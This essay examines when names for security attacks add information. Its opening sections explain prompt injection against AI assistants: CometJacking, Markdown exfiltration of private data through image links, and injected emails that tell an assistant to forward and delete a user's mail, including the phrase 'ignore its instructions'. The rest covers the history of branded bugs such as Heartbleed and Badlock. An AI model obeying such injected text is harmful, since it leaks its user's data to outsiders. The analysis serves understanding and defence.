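# Named Attacks on AI Systems: When a Name Adds Information and When It Overstates Novelty or Risk

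## What exactly is being named: a flaw, a class of flaws or a way of attacking?

Security researchers who find a way to attack an AI system often publish it under an invented name, sometimes with a logo and a website. Other researchers then argue about whether the name describes anything new. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, announced "CometJacking", an attack in which one crafted link makes the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser leak its user's email and calendar. The usual response to such an announcement is that the attack is just another case of prompt injection.

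The title of Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* comes close to giving that answer. The news report he quotes there uses both descriptions, "a new attack" and "a prompt-injection attack", within a few lines. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also presents a new technique that works by prompt injection. The two descriptions are compatible because LayerX's claim is about the route into the browser, while the sceptic is talking about the kind of flaw it exploits. In *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, LayerX stresses that the link works "without any malicious page content".

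### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a translation app built on an LLM. The easy way to build one is to write the instruction "Translate the following into French" and have the software add whatever the user types to the end. If a user types a request to ignore the previous instructions and recite a poem like a pirate, there is a good chance that the model will recite the poem instead of translating the request into French.

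The example is harmless, but it shows the whole mechanism. The developer's instruction and the user's text reach the model as a single string, and the model cannot reliably tell which part has authority over the other. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Both attacks come from joining trusted instructions to untrusted input. Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* gives an earlier example, from the 1960s, when playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller a free call. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not get rid of the general problem because the voice and the switching commands travelled down the same line.

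In indirect prompt injection, the malicious text comes from a source other than the user. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) describes attackers who hide instructions in documents, emails and websites that an AI tool has permission to read. Willison imagines a stranger emailing an assistant named Marvin and telling it to search its owner's inbox for "password reset", forward the results to the stranger and delete the evidence.

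A jailbreak is different, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something that its safety training or filters should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The same trick of wording can sometimes serve both purposes, but the victims differ, and so do the people who can fix the problem. An email company can stop Marvin from forwarding mail to strangers, but that won't stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas.

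### Four things a name can refer to

A weakness class is a type of flaw that recurs across products. SQL injection is one and prompt injection is another.

A vulnerability is one exploitable flaw in a particular product. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, has an example from GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems ("issues"). In several ranges of versions before 17.8.2, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Upgrading GitLab fixes that flaw but does not fix prompt injection in general.

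An attack technique is a repeatable way of exploiting a weakness, and it may work on many products. Willison describes one that he calls Markdown exfiltration. The attacker uses text to instruct the chatbot to look up private data, encode it and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat window tries to load the image, it requests that address, and the data is recorded in the attacker's logs. Willison's list of systems in which people reported this has 14 entries from April 2023 to February 2025, including Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. This one technique therefore exploited at least 14 vulnerabilities, all in a single class.

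A branded attack is a vulnerability or technique that someone has published under a promotional name. The brand reflects how the finding was publicized, so it can refer to a single flaw or something broader. Heartbleed was a bug in one encryption library, and EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Names can also refer to whole classes, as "prompt injection" does. CometJacking is harder to classify. LayerX demonstrated it against one browser, which makes it a vulnerability in Comet, but ThaiCERT describes it as a technique, which would be accurate if the same trick with links worked on other AI browsers.

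Many disputes come from this ambiguity. One is over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, says that it rarely is one by itself. His exception is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who plants text in the logs can persuade it not to raise them, and no design change short of having a human read every alert would prevent that. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that anyone who accepts SQL injection as a vulnerability must, to be consistent, accept prompt injection too. But Miessler is comparing two classes, while Thacker is asking what went wrong in a given product, so they could both be right on these points.

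The remaining substantive question is whether a limitation that nobody knows how to remove should count as a flaw. Miessler thinks it should, and gives the analogy of a pope who stands close to crowds. The pope's guards may come up with a body double if they think of the closeness as a vulnerability, but not if they think of it as part of the job.

The label "prompt injection again" can also be wrong. In August 2026, Willison (2026) classified an attack involving coding agents as prompt injection, but a reader pointed out that the model never followed any malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and reclassified it as a "confused environment attack", meaning that the agent's environment led to the exploit.

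### The catalogues: CWE, CVE and CVSS

The security industry has official labels as well, and three of them come up constantly.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of weakness classes that MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains with outside contributors. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Prompt injection got its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, in November 2024. The entry is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives.

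MITRE places CWE-1427 under CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input without neutralising the dangerous parts. A critic could therefore dispute the novelty of prompt injection by calling it a form of command injection, and how broad a category to use is to some degree a choice. MITRE also lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term that applies whether the cause is this weakness or another. It advises that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may have different root causes and need different entries, so two attacks commonly called prompt injection may not share a weakness in MITRE's sense.

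MITRE acknowledges in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, its April 2026 guide to the AI-related part of the list, that it is still difficult to separate common AI attacks from their underlying weaknesses. It adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. Members of the CVE Board have also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities in AI products from weaknesses and exploits.

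That board helps run the second catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each vulnerability a number. The GitLab flaw is CVE-2024-3303. The numbers let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) puts the number of records at 327,000. The CVE Program wants every public disclosure that meets its criteria to get a number "regardless of severity level", so press releases that present a CVE number as a sign of seriousness are misusing it.

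Severity has its own scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether a victim has to do anything, and how much data or control the attacker gains. Art Manion, a vulnerability researcher at the firm Tharros, explains in Help Net Security's *Fixing vulnerability data quality requires fixing the architecture first* that base scores convey technical severity and that users have to add their local context to judge risk. He thinks the context probably matters more, and that excitement about a score of 9.8 distracts people from assessing it.

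The score also depends on the version of CVSS used. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, includes a prompt-injection flaw in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix. The flaw scores 5.3 under CVSS version 4.0, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 2.0.

### When do two reports concern the same flaw?

The catalogues don't settle whether a finding is a repeat, and this problem didn't start with AI. In 2014 CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a single notice about Android apps that failed to check the certificates of the websites they connected to. The notice eventually covered 23,667 apps, and CERT/CC gave each app its own identifier, so the same finding could be counted as one flaw or as 23,667. CERT/CC holds that every database has to decide what it counts as one flaw according to its purpose. It supported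 a scheme in which two records could be equal or unequal, one could contain the other, or the two could overlap.

Manion and Jay Jacobs, a security data researcher, have worked on this question for about two years. Jacobs (2026) reports in *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis* that they collected 29 published definitions of "vulnerability" and found that none handled the disputed cases. Jacobs's favourite disputed case is CVE-2020-19909, an arithmetic overflow in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. To trigger it, an attacker must set an option on curl's command line. Anyone who can do that can already run commands, so the attacker gains nothing. Curl's maintainer accepted that it was a bug but denied that it was a security problem, and the record is still tagged "disputed".

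Jacobs and Manion propose a definition of a vulnerability with four parts: a system *S*, a fault *f* in it, a set of conditions *C* covering both the attacker and the surroundings, and a security failure *F* that the fault leads to under those conditions. They call the vulnerability a "disposition" of the system, in the philosophical sense that glass is fragile even when it has not broken. The curl case has a system, a fault and a set of conditions but no security failure, so it is only a bug. Jacobs notes that current CVE records have places for the product and the fault, but no shared vocabulary for the conditions or the security failure.

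Even this does not provide a way to tell whether two vulnerabilities are the same. Manion told Help Net Security that he and his colleagues had looked for a minimum set of facts that could confirm that entries in two databases described the same vulnerability, and had concluded that there probably is no such set.

The slots are still useful for seeing what people disagree about. For CometJacking, *S* is the Comet browser, and the fault *f* is that the assistant treats text from a link as instructions. *C* includes a user who has connected an email account, and *F* is that an outsider reads the mail. An attack that hides its instructions in the text of a web page has the same *F* and nearly the same *f*, but a different *C*, because it needs a poisoned page and CometJacking does not. Critics who compare faults see CometJacking as a repeat, while LayerX saw something new because it compared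 conditions. The difference in conditions matters in practice because a filter that scans only page text would miss the instructions in the link.

### New, severe, likely

Whether an attack is new, how much damage it could do and whether anyone will use it are separate questions, but announcements tend to conflate them.

In one hypothetical case, a hospital gives an AI assistant access to patient records and permission to send email. An outsider writes to the assistant, telling it to ignore its instructions and send the last hundred files, and it complies. The technique is as old as the term "prompt injection", but the result is a disaster. In a second case, a researcher is the first to discover that a chatbot will obey instructions written as knitting patterns, and she names the technique PurlJacking. Her chatbot recommends cheese, holds no private data and has no tools, so the attack is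 harmless there and changes only the recommendations she sees. The same technique would be severe against the hospital's assistant, because severity depends on the system being attacked.

New attack techniques may also be easy to find. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, says that there are infinitely many prompt injection attacks and no way to block them as a class. If he is right, a patient researcher can always find another one, so an attack's novelty is weak evidence that it matters.

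It is also a mistake to assume that a flaw is less serious because it belongs to a known class. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Prompt injection had been known for years by then, but Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant.

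The ranking of a class also doesn't apply to every attack in it. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition of a widely cited industry list keeps prompt injection in first place. PurlJacking belongs to that class, but its only effect so far has been the sale of some Gouda.

Judging likelihood requires different evidence, about what attackers do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA records flaws that attackers have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). In November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a page from a data aggregator, listed 17 CVEs under prompt injection. Eleven were rated high in severity, and none were in KEV. This is at best weak evidence of how often attackers exploit prompt injection, because CIRCL counts 29 records under the same heading and at least one of vuln.today's 17 looks misfiled. That one concerns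 the order in which a Johnson Controls installer searches for its files, which belongs under CWE-427 rather than CWE-1427.

Small conditions can greatly change how likely an attack is. According to the report that Schneier quotes, CometJacking needs no user interaction, but according to ThaiCERT's notice, the victim has to click on the link.

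## How did software bugs come to have names and logos, and why did people object?

Malicious programs had names long before bugs did. The Melissa virus spread by email in 1999 and the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers in 2003, and people needed names for them because they were already doing damage. Antivirus companies often gave the same program different names. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *CME in Practice*, in 2005 MITRE began publishing the Common Malware Enumeration, a list that gave each program one identifier alongside the companies' own names for it.

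The flaws that such programs exploited usually had only numbers. The Conficker worm infected many Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had announced in 2008 as MS08-067. Gee's *Why I hate named vulnerabilities* (2015) says this flaw was probably as bad as they get, and that it had no fancy name, website or marketing programme. Cryptographers were an exception, and by 2014 they had published attacks called BEAST, CRIME and Lucky13 (Matthew Green, *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed*, Cryptography Engineering, 2014).

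### Heartbleed, April 2014

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. One of its functions, called heartbeat, checks that a connection is still open. A bug in this function let an attacker send a small crafted request and get back chunks of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or private keys.

Researchers at Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a security company, found the bug independently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the ‘Heartbleed’ bug got its name* (2014), Codenomicon developer Ossi Herrala came up with "Heartbleed" on Saturday 5 April, because the heartbeat function was bleeding data. The company acquired heartbleed.com the same day. It drew a logo of a dripping heart, wrote a list of questions and answers, and opened the site on Monday, after the patch came out. David Chartier, Codenomicon's chief executive, said the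 company wanted the news to reach people beyond the usual security insiders.

Naked Security's *Heartbleed, ImageTragick, Badlock* recalls that Heartbleed made headlines in outlets that normally ignored security. Ordinary people also needed to change their passwords once a site had repaired its servers. The Los Angeles Times article shows why a number wouldn't have worked as well. Its reporter explained that "CVE-2014-0160" indicated the line of code that had the bug, but it is a catalogue number that includes the year 2014.

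Patrick McKenzie thought Codenomicon had done open-source developers a service, and he advises them to give important projects their own websites. In Kalzumeus' *What Heartbleed Can Teach The OSS Community About Marketing* (2014), he argues that people want something to link to, and that heartbleed.com became the standard explanation because it came first, was comprehensive and had its own domain, which cost $8.95. Chartier went further and credited the name and the "cute" logo for how quickly organisations acted, according to CMO's *Marketing experts highlight brand lessons in Heartbleed security flaw*. But he was judging his own company's campaign, and a bug this bad might have got a quick response under any name.

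The early objections were mostly about Codenomicon's conduct. Zalewski (2014), a security researcher writing to the oss-security mailing list, found it "somewhat perplexing" that the company had time to register a vanity domain two days before anyone passed its report to OpenSSL. Naked Security wondered whether the logo was a way of grabbing credit, since Google's researchers had found the bug slightly earlier and quietly supplied patches. eWEEK reports that the OpenSSL developers didn't use the name in their advisory, and Green called Heartbleed "a truly awful name". But it was hard to accuse Codenomicon of exaggerating, because the bug was new, severe and easy to exploit. Later campaigns used the same format for flaws that did not have all three qualities.

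### Shellshock and VENOM

Five months later Stéphane Chazelas found a serious flaw in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on many Unix and Linux systems. He proposed the name "bashdoor", but it did not catch on (Wheeler, 2014, *Who named shellshock?*). The name that stuck, "ShellShock", seems to have begun as a joke. According to Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands*, the researcher Davi Ottenheimer tweeted that the discovery was "nice. but it's not big until there's a logo", and Andreas Lindh replied with a logo and the name.

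Robert Graham, a security researcher, insists in Errata Security's *Who named "shellshock"?* (2014) that Lindh's tweet is the absolute origin of the name. Graham himself spread the name through his blog posts, which reporters picked up. He then scanned the internet for the bug and included a pointer to his "shellshock scan" post in every request, so the word appeared in web server logs everywhere. Zalewski doubted that the name came from Twitter, because he had found a news article from 8 a.m. on 24 September that used it but no earlier tweets that did. He suspected that people who had received advance notice were talking to the press.

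No company planned the first bug name, whoever came up with it. People wanted a word for the bug and took the first one that sounded right. In February 2015, the consulting firm JAS Global Advisors published a Windows flaw and expected everyone to use the CVE number, but people called it JASBug.

VENOM, in May 2015, was the first big case in which a bug clearly got more publicity than it warranted. The security company CrowdStrike had found a bug in the floppy-drive code of virtualisation software, which lets one physical machine run several separate "virtual" ones. An attacker could use the bug to break out of a virtual machine. The name stands for Virtualized Environment Neglected Operations Manipulation, a phrase clearly chosen to fit the acronym. According to Gee, the announcement was also preceded by a secret press briefing.

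*Fortune* announced that VENOM, a serious bug, "shatters cloud security". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies were "scrambling", and a day later wrote that anyone who blinked might have missed it. As The Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization* points out, the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave VENOM 7.5 out of 10, just inside the high range. The database had listed nearly 800 other high-risk bugs that year, some scored at 10 and many in very popular software.

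A score of 7.5 is not trivial, and Gee calls VENOM an interesting find that could affect many hosting companies under the right conditions. He complains that the attention a flaw gets now depends on how well its finder promotes it. Most experts agreed that VENOM was widespread but hard to exploit, and the headlines conveyed only that it was widespread.

### Badlock, 2016

In late March 2016, the German IT company SerNet announced that a "crucial security bug" called Badlock affected Windows and Samba, a program that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. Badlock already had a logo, a website and a hashtag, but SerNet gave no details and promised patches for 12 April, about three weeks later.

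SerNet argued that attackers would study the patch and quickly write exploits, so administrators should be prepared to install it at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Security Firm Fires Starting Pistol on Badlock Bug* questions how much anyone can prepare for a bug without knowing what it is. It also quotes a tweet, later deleted, in which SerNet's co-founder Johannes Loxen wrote that marketing for the company was "a side effect of course". Others worried that "lock" referred to Samba's file-locking code, which would give attackers a three-week head start on finding the bug. SerNet replied that the name was generic, and the flaw turned out to have nothing to do with locking.

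Badlock was also less serious than people had feared. An attacker could impersonate a user or knock a file server offline, but in most cases had to be inside the network already, according to The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016). Microsoft rated the Windows flaw "important" rather than "critical". Someone set up a parody site called sadlock.org.

Michael Gorelik of the security company Morphisec made the strongest complaint. Microsoft published 14 other bulletins along with the Badlock fix, and he told reporters that the hype had drawn attention away from dozens of truly severe flaws. He says in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Samba Patch “Badlock” Vulnerability* that IT teams cannot keep up with the number of patches, so people who mislead them by "crying wolf" about which to install first can do real harm.

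Two points count in SerNet's favor. Red Hat, which distributes Samba with its version of Linux, called the related issues critical, as Softpedia's *Badlock faciliated MitM and DDoS attacks* reports, so the disappointment partly depended on which software people ran. The name also covered a bundle of flaws with nine CVE identifiers between them. SerNet said that a name could serve as a unique identifier across different numbering schemes, and "Badlock" was easier to use than nine numbers, though SerNet could have waited until the day of the patch to publish it.

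### The AMD flaws and EFAIL, 2018

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company founded the year before, announced 13 flaws in processors made by AMD. It gave the flaws names such as Ryzenfall and publicized them with several videos and a website called AMDFlaws.com. Researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days' notice before publishing, but Tom's Hardware reports that CTS Labs gave AMD 24 hours.

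One possible explanation appeared in a disclaimer on the company's website, where Notebookcheck noticed CTS Labs' statement that it might have "an economic interest" in the matter. Viceroy Research, a firm with a history of publishing bad news about companies while betting on their shares to fall, quickly published an "obituary" of AMD, according to PC Perspective's *Much Ado About Nothing?* (2018). Viceroy stood to gain if AMD's share price dropped. Its founder said that he had received the report from an anonymous source, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*. Both firms denied having a financial relationship, TechPowerUp reports.

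Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that the CTS Labs disclosure looked more like stock manipulation than a security advisory. Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, had seen the technical report and replied that the bugs were real and the exploit code worked, "regardless of the hype". HotHardware's *Linus Torvalds Calls BS On CTS Labs* quotes both men, and their statements are compatible. A suspicious motive is a good reason to ask for independent confirmation, and Guido supplied it. He also gave worried owners of AMD computers more information than the website's name did: every flaw required administrator privileges, so an attacker needed substantial control of the machine before using it.

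The dispute over EFAIL, two months later, was about advice. A team from two German universities and the chip company NXP had found a way to read email encrypted with either of the main standards, S/MIME, which is common in large companies, and PGP, which is popular with journalists and activists. The attacker gets hold of an encrypted message, alters it and sends it to the victim. When the victim's email program decrypts the message, the secret text ends up inside a web link, such as the address of an image, and the program sends the text to the attacker when it loads the image. Markdown exfiltration, the chatbot technique that Willison describes, gets data out in a similar way.

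The researchers planned to publish on 15 May 2018. The day before, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told people to temporarily disable PGP in their email programs and use an encrypted messaging app such as Signal. The developers of PGP software were furious. Phil Zimmermann, who invented PGP, and the email company Proton issued a statement comparing the advice to removing all doors because some locks can be broken, according to ITPro's *PGP isn't broken and you don't need to disable it, says inventor*. Proton recommended updating the affected programs instead.

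In *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?*, on Cryptography Engineering, Green defends the EFF's advice because it was temporary and because an updated program does not fully protect its user. An attacker can recover the same message from anyone else who received it and has a vulnerable program. I think this makes the advice to update weaker than it sounds, although Proton also told people to check what their contacts were using.

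The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the age of the problem. Werner Koch, the main author of GnuPG, which does the encryption for many PGP email clients, called the EFF's warning "pretty overblown" in *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME* (2018). He pointed out that everyone had long known about the danger of links in emails, and that GnuPG had had a check for altered messages since about 2001 and printed a warning when the check was missing. Green agreed that the basic problems were years old but thought this made matters worse, since so many programs still ignored the warning. Koch was right that the weakness was not new, but people whose email programs leaked were still at risk.

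The publicity gave a distorted picture of which programs Efail affected. Every S/MIME program was vulnerable, while for PGP it depended on the program. Yet the EFF's post mentioned PGP 51 times and S/MIME once, according to TechTarget's *Efail disclosure troubles highlight branded vulnerability issues*. In the same article, Jesse Victors of the software company Synopsys says that a website and a short name make it very easy to overstate a flaw's impact. Here they also seem to have drawn attention away from S/MIME. Robert J. Hansen, a PGP developer quoted in *A postmortem on Efail* (McGinnes, 2018), was more forgiving. He expects people who develop attacks to overstate the attacks' importance, because they are too close to the problem to see how it affects users.

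### The CUPS flaws, 2024: hype without a name

On 23 September 2024, Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher, posted that he had found a way to run commands remotely on all GNU/Linux systems without a password, and that the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 out of 10. He did not say which program was affected or give the flaw a catchy name or logo, but the score had much the same effect. Ullrich (2024) recalls in *Patch for Critical CUPS vulnerability* that people were soon talking about a "Doomsday 9.9" bug.

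The program was CUPS, which handles printing on most Linux desktops. An attacker sends a computer a message announcing a new printer. The computer requests the printer's description, and the attacker sends back one with a command hidden in it. The computer adds the printer without notifying the user and runs the command when somebody prints to it.

Margaritelli and the developers had planned to publish on 6 October. The details leaked, so he published on 26 September with two hours' notice, according to Solar Designer's *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities* (2024). The alarm then subsided. In OpenPrinting's *cups-browsed Remote Code Execution vulnerability*, the CUPS developers say he "really overhyped" the flaws. Servers on the internet seldom run this software, the attack works only if someone prints to the fake printer, and the attacker's command runs under a restricted account that cannot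 read users' home directories. The final severity scores were between 8.4 and 9.1.

The number of exposed machines is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Highly Anticipated Linux Flaw Allows Remote Code Execution* cites a search that found at least 75,000 on the internet, while Margaritelli says his own scans drew replies from hundreds of thousands. A Red Hat engineer, not Margaritelli, estimated the 9.9 score, and Margaritelli admits he wouldn't rate the impact that high.

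Margaritelli's defence of the drama is the best argument for publicity in any of these cases. In *Attacking UNIX Systems via CUPS, Part I* (2024), he writes that the research took him two days and that he spent the next 22 arguing with developers about whether the bugs were worth fixing. He then used "a pinch of drama" to change their priorities, and he says more fixes followed two tweets than all the earlier discussion. The developers, however, say that one of them had already prepared patches, and that Ubuntu's security team applied them quickly once the post and the leak had set a deadline. Both accounts are consistent with the publicity having sped up the fixes. The developers also thank Margaritelli and say that the software needs investigators like him.

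### Are names worth the trouble?

The simplest argument for names is that people remember them. Grooten (2016), in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*, likes them because readers recognise them more easily than numbers. Chris Eng of the security company Veracode would rather go back to CVE numbers, which he says "aren't that hard to remember", but he acknowledges that it is useful not to worry about typing CVE-2009-1324 instead of CVE-2009-1423.

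A memorable name can still mislead. Christopher Dawson, who edited a blog for the security company Fortinet, complained that the flaw called Sandworm "wasn't even a worm". Technical labels can mislead too. Willison first labelled the "confused environment attack" as prompt injection, which would have led a defender to look for hidden instructions that weren't there.

Eng's larger worry is that people take a brand as a sign of danger. Grooten replies that security professionals should be able to look past the marketing to the technical details. That is reasonable when details are available, but he notes that Badlock came without any. The advice also assumes that professionals decide what to fix first. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, told Axios that companies without a mature way of setting priorities fix branded flaws first, because customers and partners ask about them and the companies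 want to be seen handling the issue.

Gee saw what this can lead to when he tested one organisation's website. POODLE was a named attack on SSLv3, an outdated version of the encryption that websites use. The administrators had blocked it by switching off SSLv3, but they had left on SSLv2, which is even older. This is only one anecdote, and without POODLE they might have left both on.

Miessler (2016), in *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, blames companies that don't install patches. He argues that they already know they should, and compares naming bugs to giving every pothole on a motorway its own website. Any organisation that needs a campaign to do basic maintenance, he says, is doomed. This is a good point about flaws with a ready patch, but it doesn't help much with Gorelik's problem, where there are too many patches to install at once and somebody has to choose. It also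 doesn't help when the developers haven't written the patch yet, as in Margaritelli's case.

Another objection was fatigue. Gee expected company boards to tire of being told that each new bug was an emergency, and Naked Security was already writing about "glamour vulnerability fatigue" in 2016. People who remember Badlock may pay less attention to the next serious flaw. Packet Storm's *CERT CC Launches Twitter Bot To Give Security Bugs Names* describes experts who had become so scornful of names that they played down some major bugs just for having one.

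Cris Thomas of IBM's security testing team disliked the practice and said that it "reeks of marketing". But he also told Axios that his team rarely finds Heartbleed or most other branded flaws any more, while it finds MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time. This is shaky evidence that branding helps get flaws fixed, because MS17-010 is the bulletin for the flaws behind EternalBlue, a leaked exploit with a very well-known name.

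### Two attempts at reform

In May 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) published rules for naming new diseases, and Dawson proposed that the security industry copy them. Some earlier disease names had been misleading. The Spanish flu did not start in Spain, and in 2009 Egypt ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs to stop swine flu, although patients were mostly catching it from other people. The rules discourage misleading names and names that cause "undue fear", and favour short, pronounceable ones such as SARS.

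Dawson suggested that VENOM could have been called VEV, for Virtualization Escape Vulnerability. That name is less frightening, but it describes a type of flaw, so the next bug of that type would need another name. Nobody could enforce such rules, either. Security has no equivalent of the WHO in medicine, and a security company may gain customers from a scary bug, whereas hospitals gain nothing from a scary disease. Dawson hoped that trade groups would discourage the practice. Axios later called the proposal a "neat idea that'll never happen".

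CERT/CC tried to avoid the problem by automating the naming. In the autumn of 2020 it launched Vulnonym, a Twitter bot that gave each new CVE identifier a name made of an adjective and a noun, such as Privileged Ukulele for CVE-2020-16006. CERT/CC researcher Leigh Metcalf wanted names that people could remember and that would not imply "how scary (or not scary)" a flaw was, according to SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities*.

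The names look random, but the bot worked them out from the number. CERT/CC took its words from Wiktionary and used a mathematical rule, the Cantor pairing function, in reverse. The function turns two whole numbers *a* and *b* into one:

π(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)/2 + *b*

Every whole number from zero up comes from exactly one pair, so the rule also works backwards. For example, 17 comes only from *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 (5 × 6/2 + 2 = 17). A bot could then take adjective 3 and noun 2 from its lists. Two flaws would never get the same pair of words if the lists were long enough and had no duplicates.

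The names are silly, but giving one to every flaw is a clever answer to Eng's concern, because having a name would no longer be a sign of importance.

Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* argues that people look for meaning in any pair of words, so random pairs will sometimes frighten them and sometimes point them to the wrong product. One name in the feed was "Terrible Meteor". "Filthy Python" sounds like a flaw in the Python programming language, but the flaw was in a video-conferencing platform that did not use Python. "Hazy Bit" sounds like a processor flaw, but it was a bug in an antivirus program that could crash a Mac. CERT/CC had removed words that it thought unsuitable and offered to replace any name that someone found offensive. That could deal with "Brisk Squirt", but not with "Python", which is misleading rather than offensive.

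CERT/CC described Vulnonym as an experiment and, as Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020) reports, expected researchers to keep choosing their own names. Researchers were still doing so five years later, when LayerX called its attack CometJacking.

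## What does a name do to attention, perceived risk and patching?

People who defend naming security flaws usually think a memorable name makes people notice a flaw and worry about it, so administrators install the patch sooner than they would if the flaw had only a number. Critics mostly agree, but complain that names have the same effect for flaws that don't deserve the worry. The evidence that names have these effects is thin, and most of the good data come from a single bug, Heartbleed.

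### Do names go to the worst flaws?

If researchers gave names and logos only to the worst flaws, a busy administrator could reasonably patch those first. Red Hat, whose products contain thousands of open-source packages, has checked several times whether the named flaws are the worst ones. *Don't judge the risk by the logo* (Cox, 2015), written when Cox was in charge of product security at Red Hat, reviews a year of flaws beginning with Heartbleed.

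Seven entries on Cox's main list have nicknames, and two of those were not vulnerabilities. Turla was malware that needed some other way into a machine, and "Grinch" made the news but required no fix. The other five are Heartbleed, Shellshock, POODLE, Ghost and FREAK. Attackers widely exploited Heartbleed, and malware exploited Shellshock. POODLE and FREAK work only for an attacker who can intercept and alter traffic between two computers, and he knew of nobody using either. Ghost was a bug in a basic Linux library, but few programs used the library in a way that let an outsider reach the bug.

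Cox concludes that the flaws with brands and the flaws that mattered overlap but "certainly don't closely match". That is fair, though his list shows a closer link between names and real attacks than his title suggests. The only two flaws he says attackers used both had names, and he reports no real attacks on any of the five entries without nicknames.

Cox gives no severity ratings, but Red Hat (2016) does in its report on 2015, using the levels Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. Critical means roughly that a worm could exploit the flaw remotely without any user action, although Red Hat extends the definition to browser flaws that need only a visit to a malicious page. Of the four flaws in the report with brand names, Red Hat rated Ghost as Critical and both FREAK and Logjam as Moderate, and the text gives no rating for VENOM. One of the four branded flaws was therefore rated Critical,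 or two if VENOM was as well.

Ghost was one of 373 Critical vulnerabilities that Red Hat fixed that year. Another, which had no logo, was in JBoss Operations Network, a tool for managing servers, and let an outsider run code on the server without a password. The total of 373 overstates how much was neglected, however, because nearly 300 of the flaws were in Adobe Flash Player, and Red Hat fixed those with just 15 updates.

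One of the four named flaws was Critical. About 27% of the 1,363 vulnerabilities Red Hat fixed in 2015 were also Critical, so by that comparison a name carried no information about severity. Without Flash, the overall share drops to about 7%, and one in four looks high. Four flaws are too few to show whether named flaws were more likely to be Critical.

For 2020, Red Hat used a different test, which was whether a branded flaw needed extra explanation for customers. It dealt with 2,040 vulnerabilities that year, noted "many" branded flaws, and thought only two of the branded ones needed that explanation.

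Red Hat's lists also can't show whether branded flaws are worse on average than unbranded ones. According to Red Hat's *Risk report update* (2015), the company included branded flaws regardless of severity, but otherwise chose flaws that were severe and easy to exploit. The unbranded flaws look serious because Red Hat left out the minor ones. The lists do support the weaker claims that some branded flaws are minor and some serious flaws have no name.

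Relying on Red Hat alone is also a problem. It rates flaws as they affect its own products, and a default setting in those products blocked the worst use of VENOM, so another company could reasonably have been more alarmed. Red Hat also has an interest in the matter, because its reviews recommend its own security team as the remedy for media hype. Croft (2021) warns in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* that organisations that analyse flaws independently may rank their severity differently.

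Fall and Kadobayashi provide a check from outside Red Hat in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System vs. Rock Star Vulnerabilities*. Of 40 CVE records behind 17 famous names, 55% were rated High, 30% Medium and 15% Low under version 2 of CVSS. But they picked the names by hand, partly by searching for phrases such as "worst vulnerabilities of computer history", and mixed branded flaws with flaws that became famous because a worm used them.

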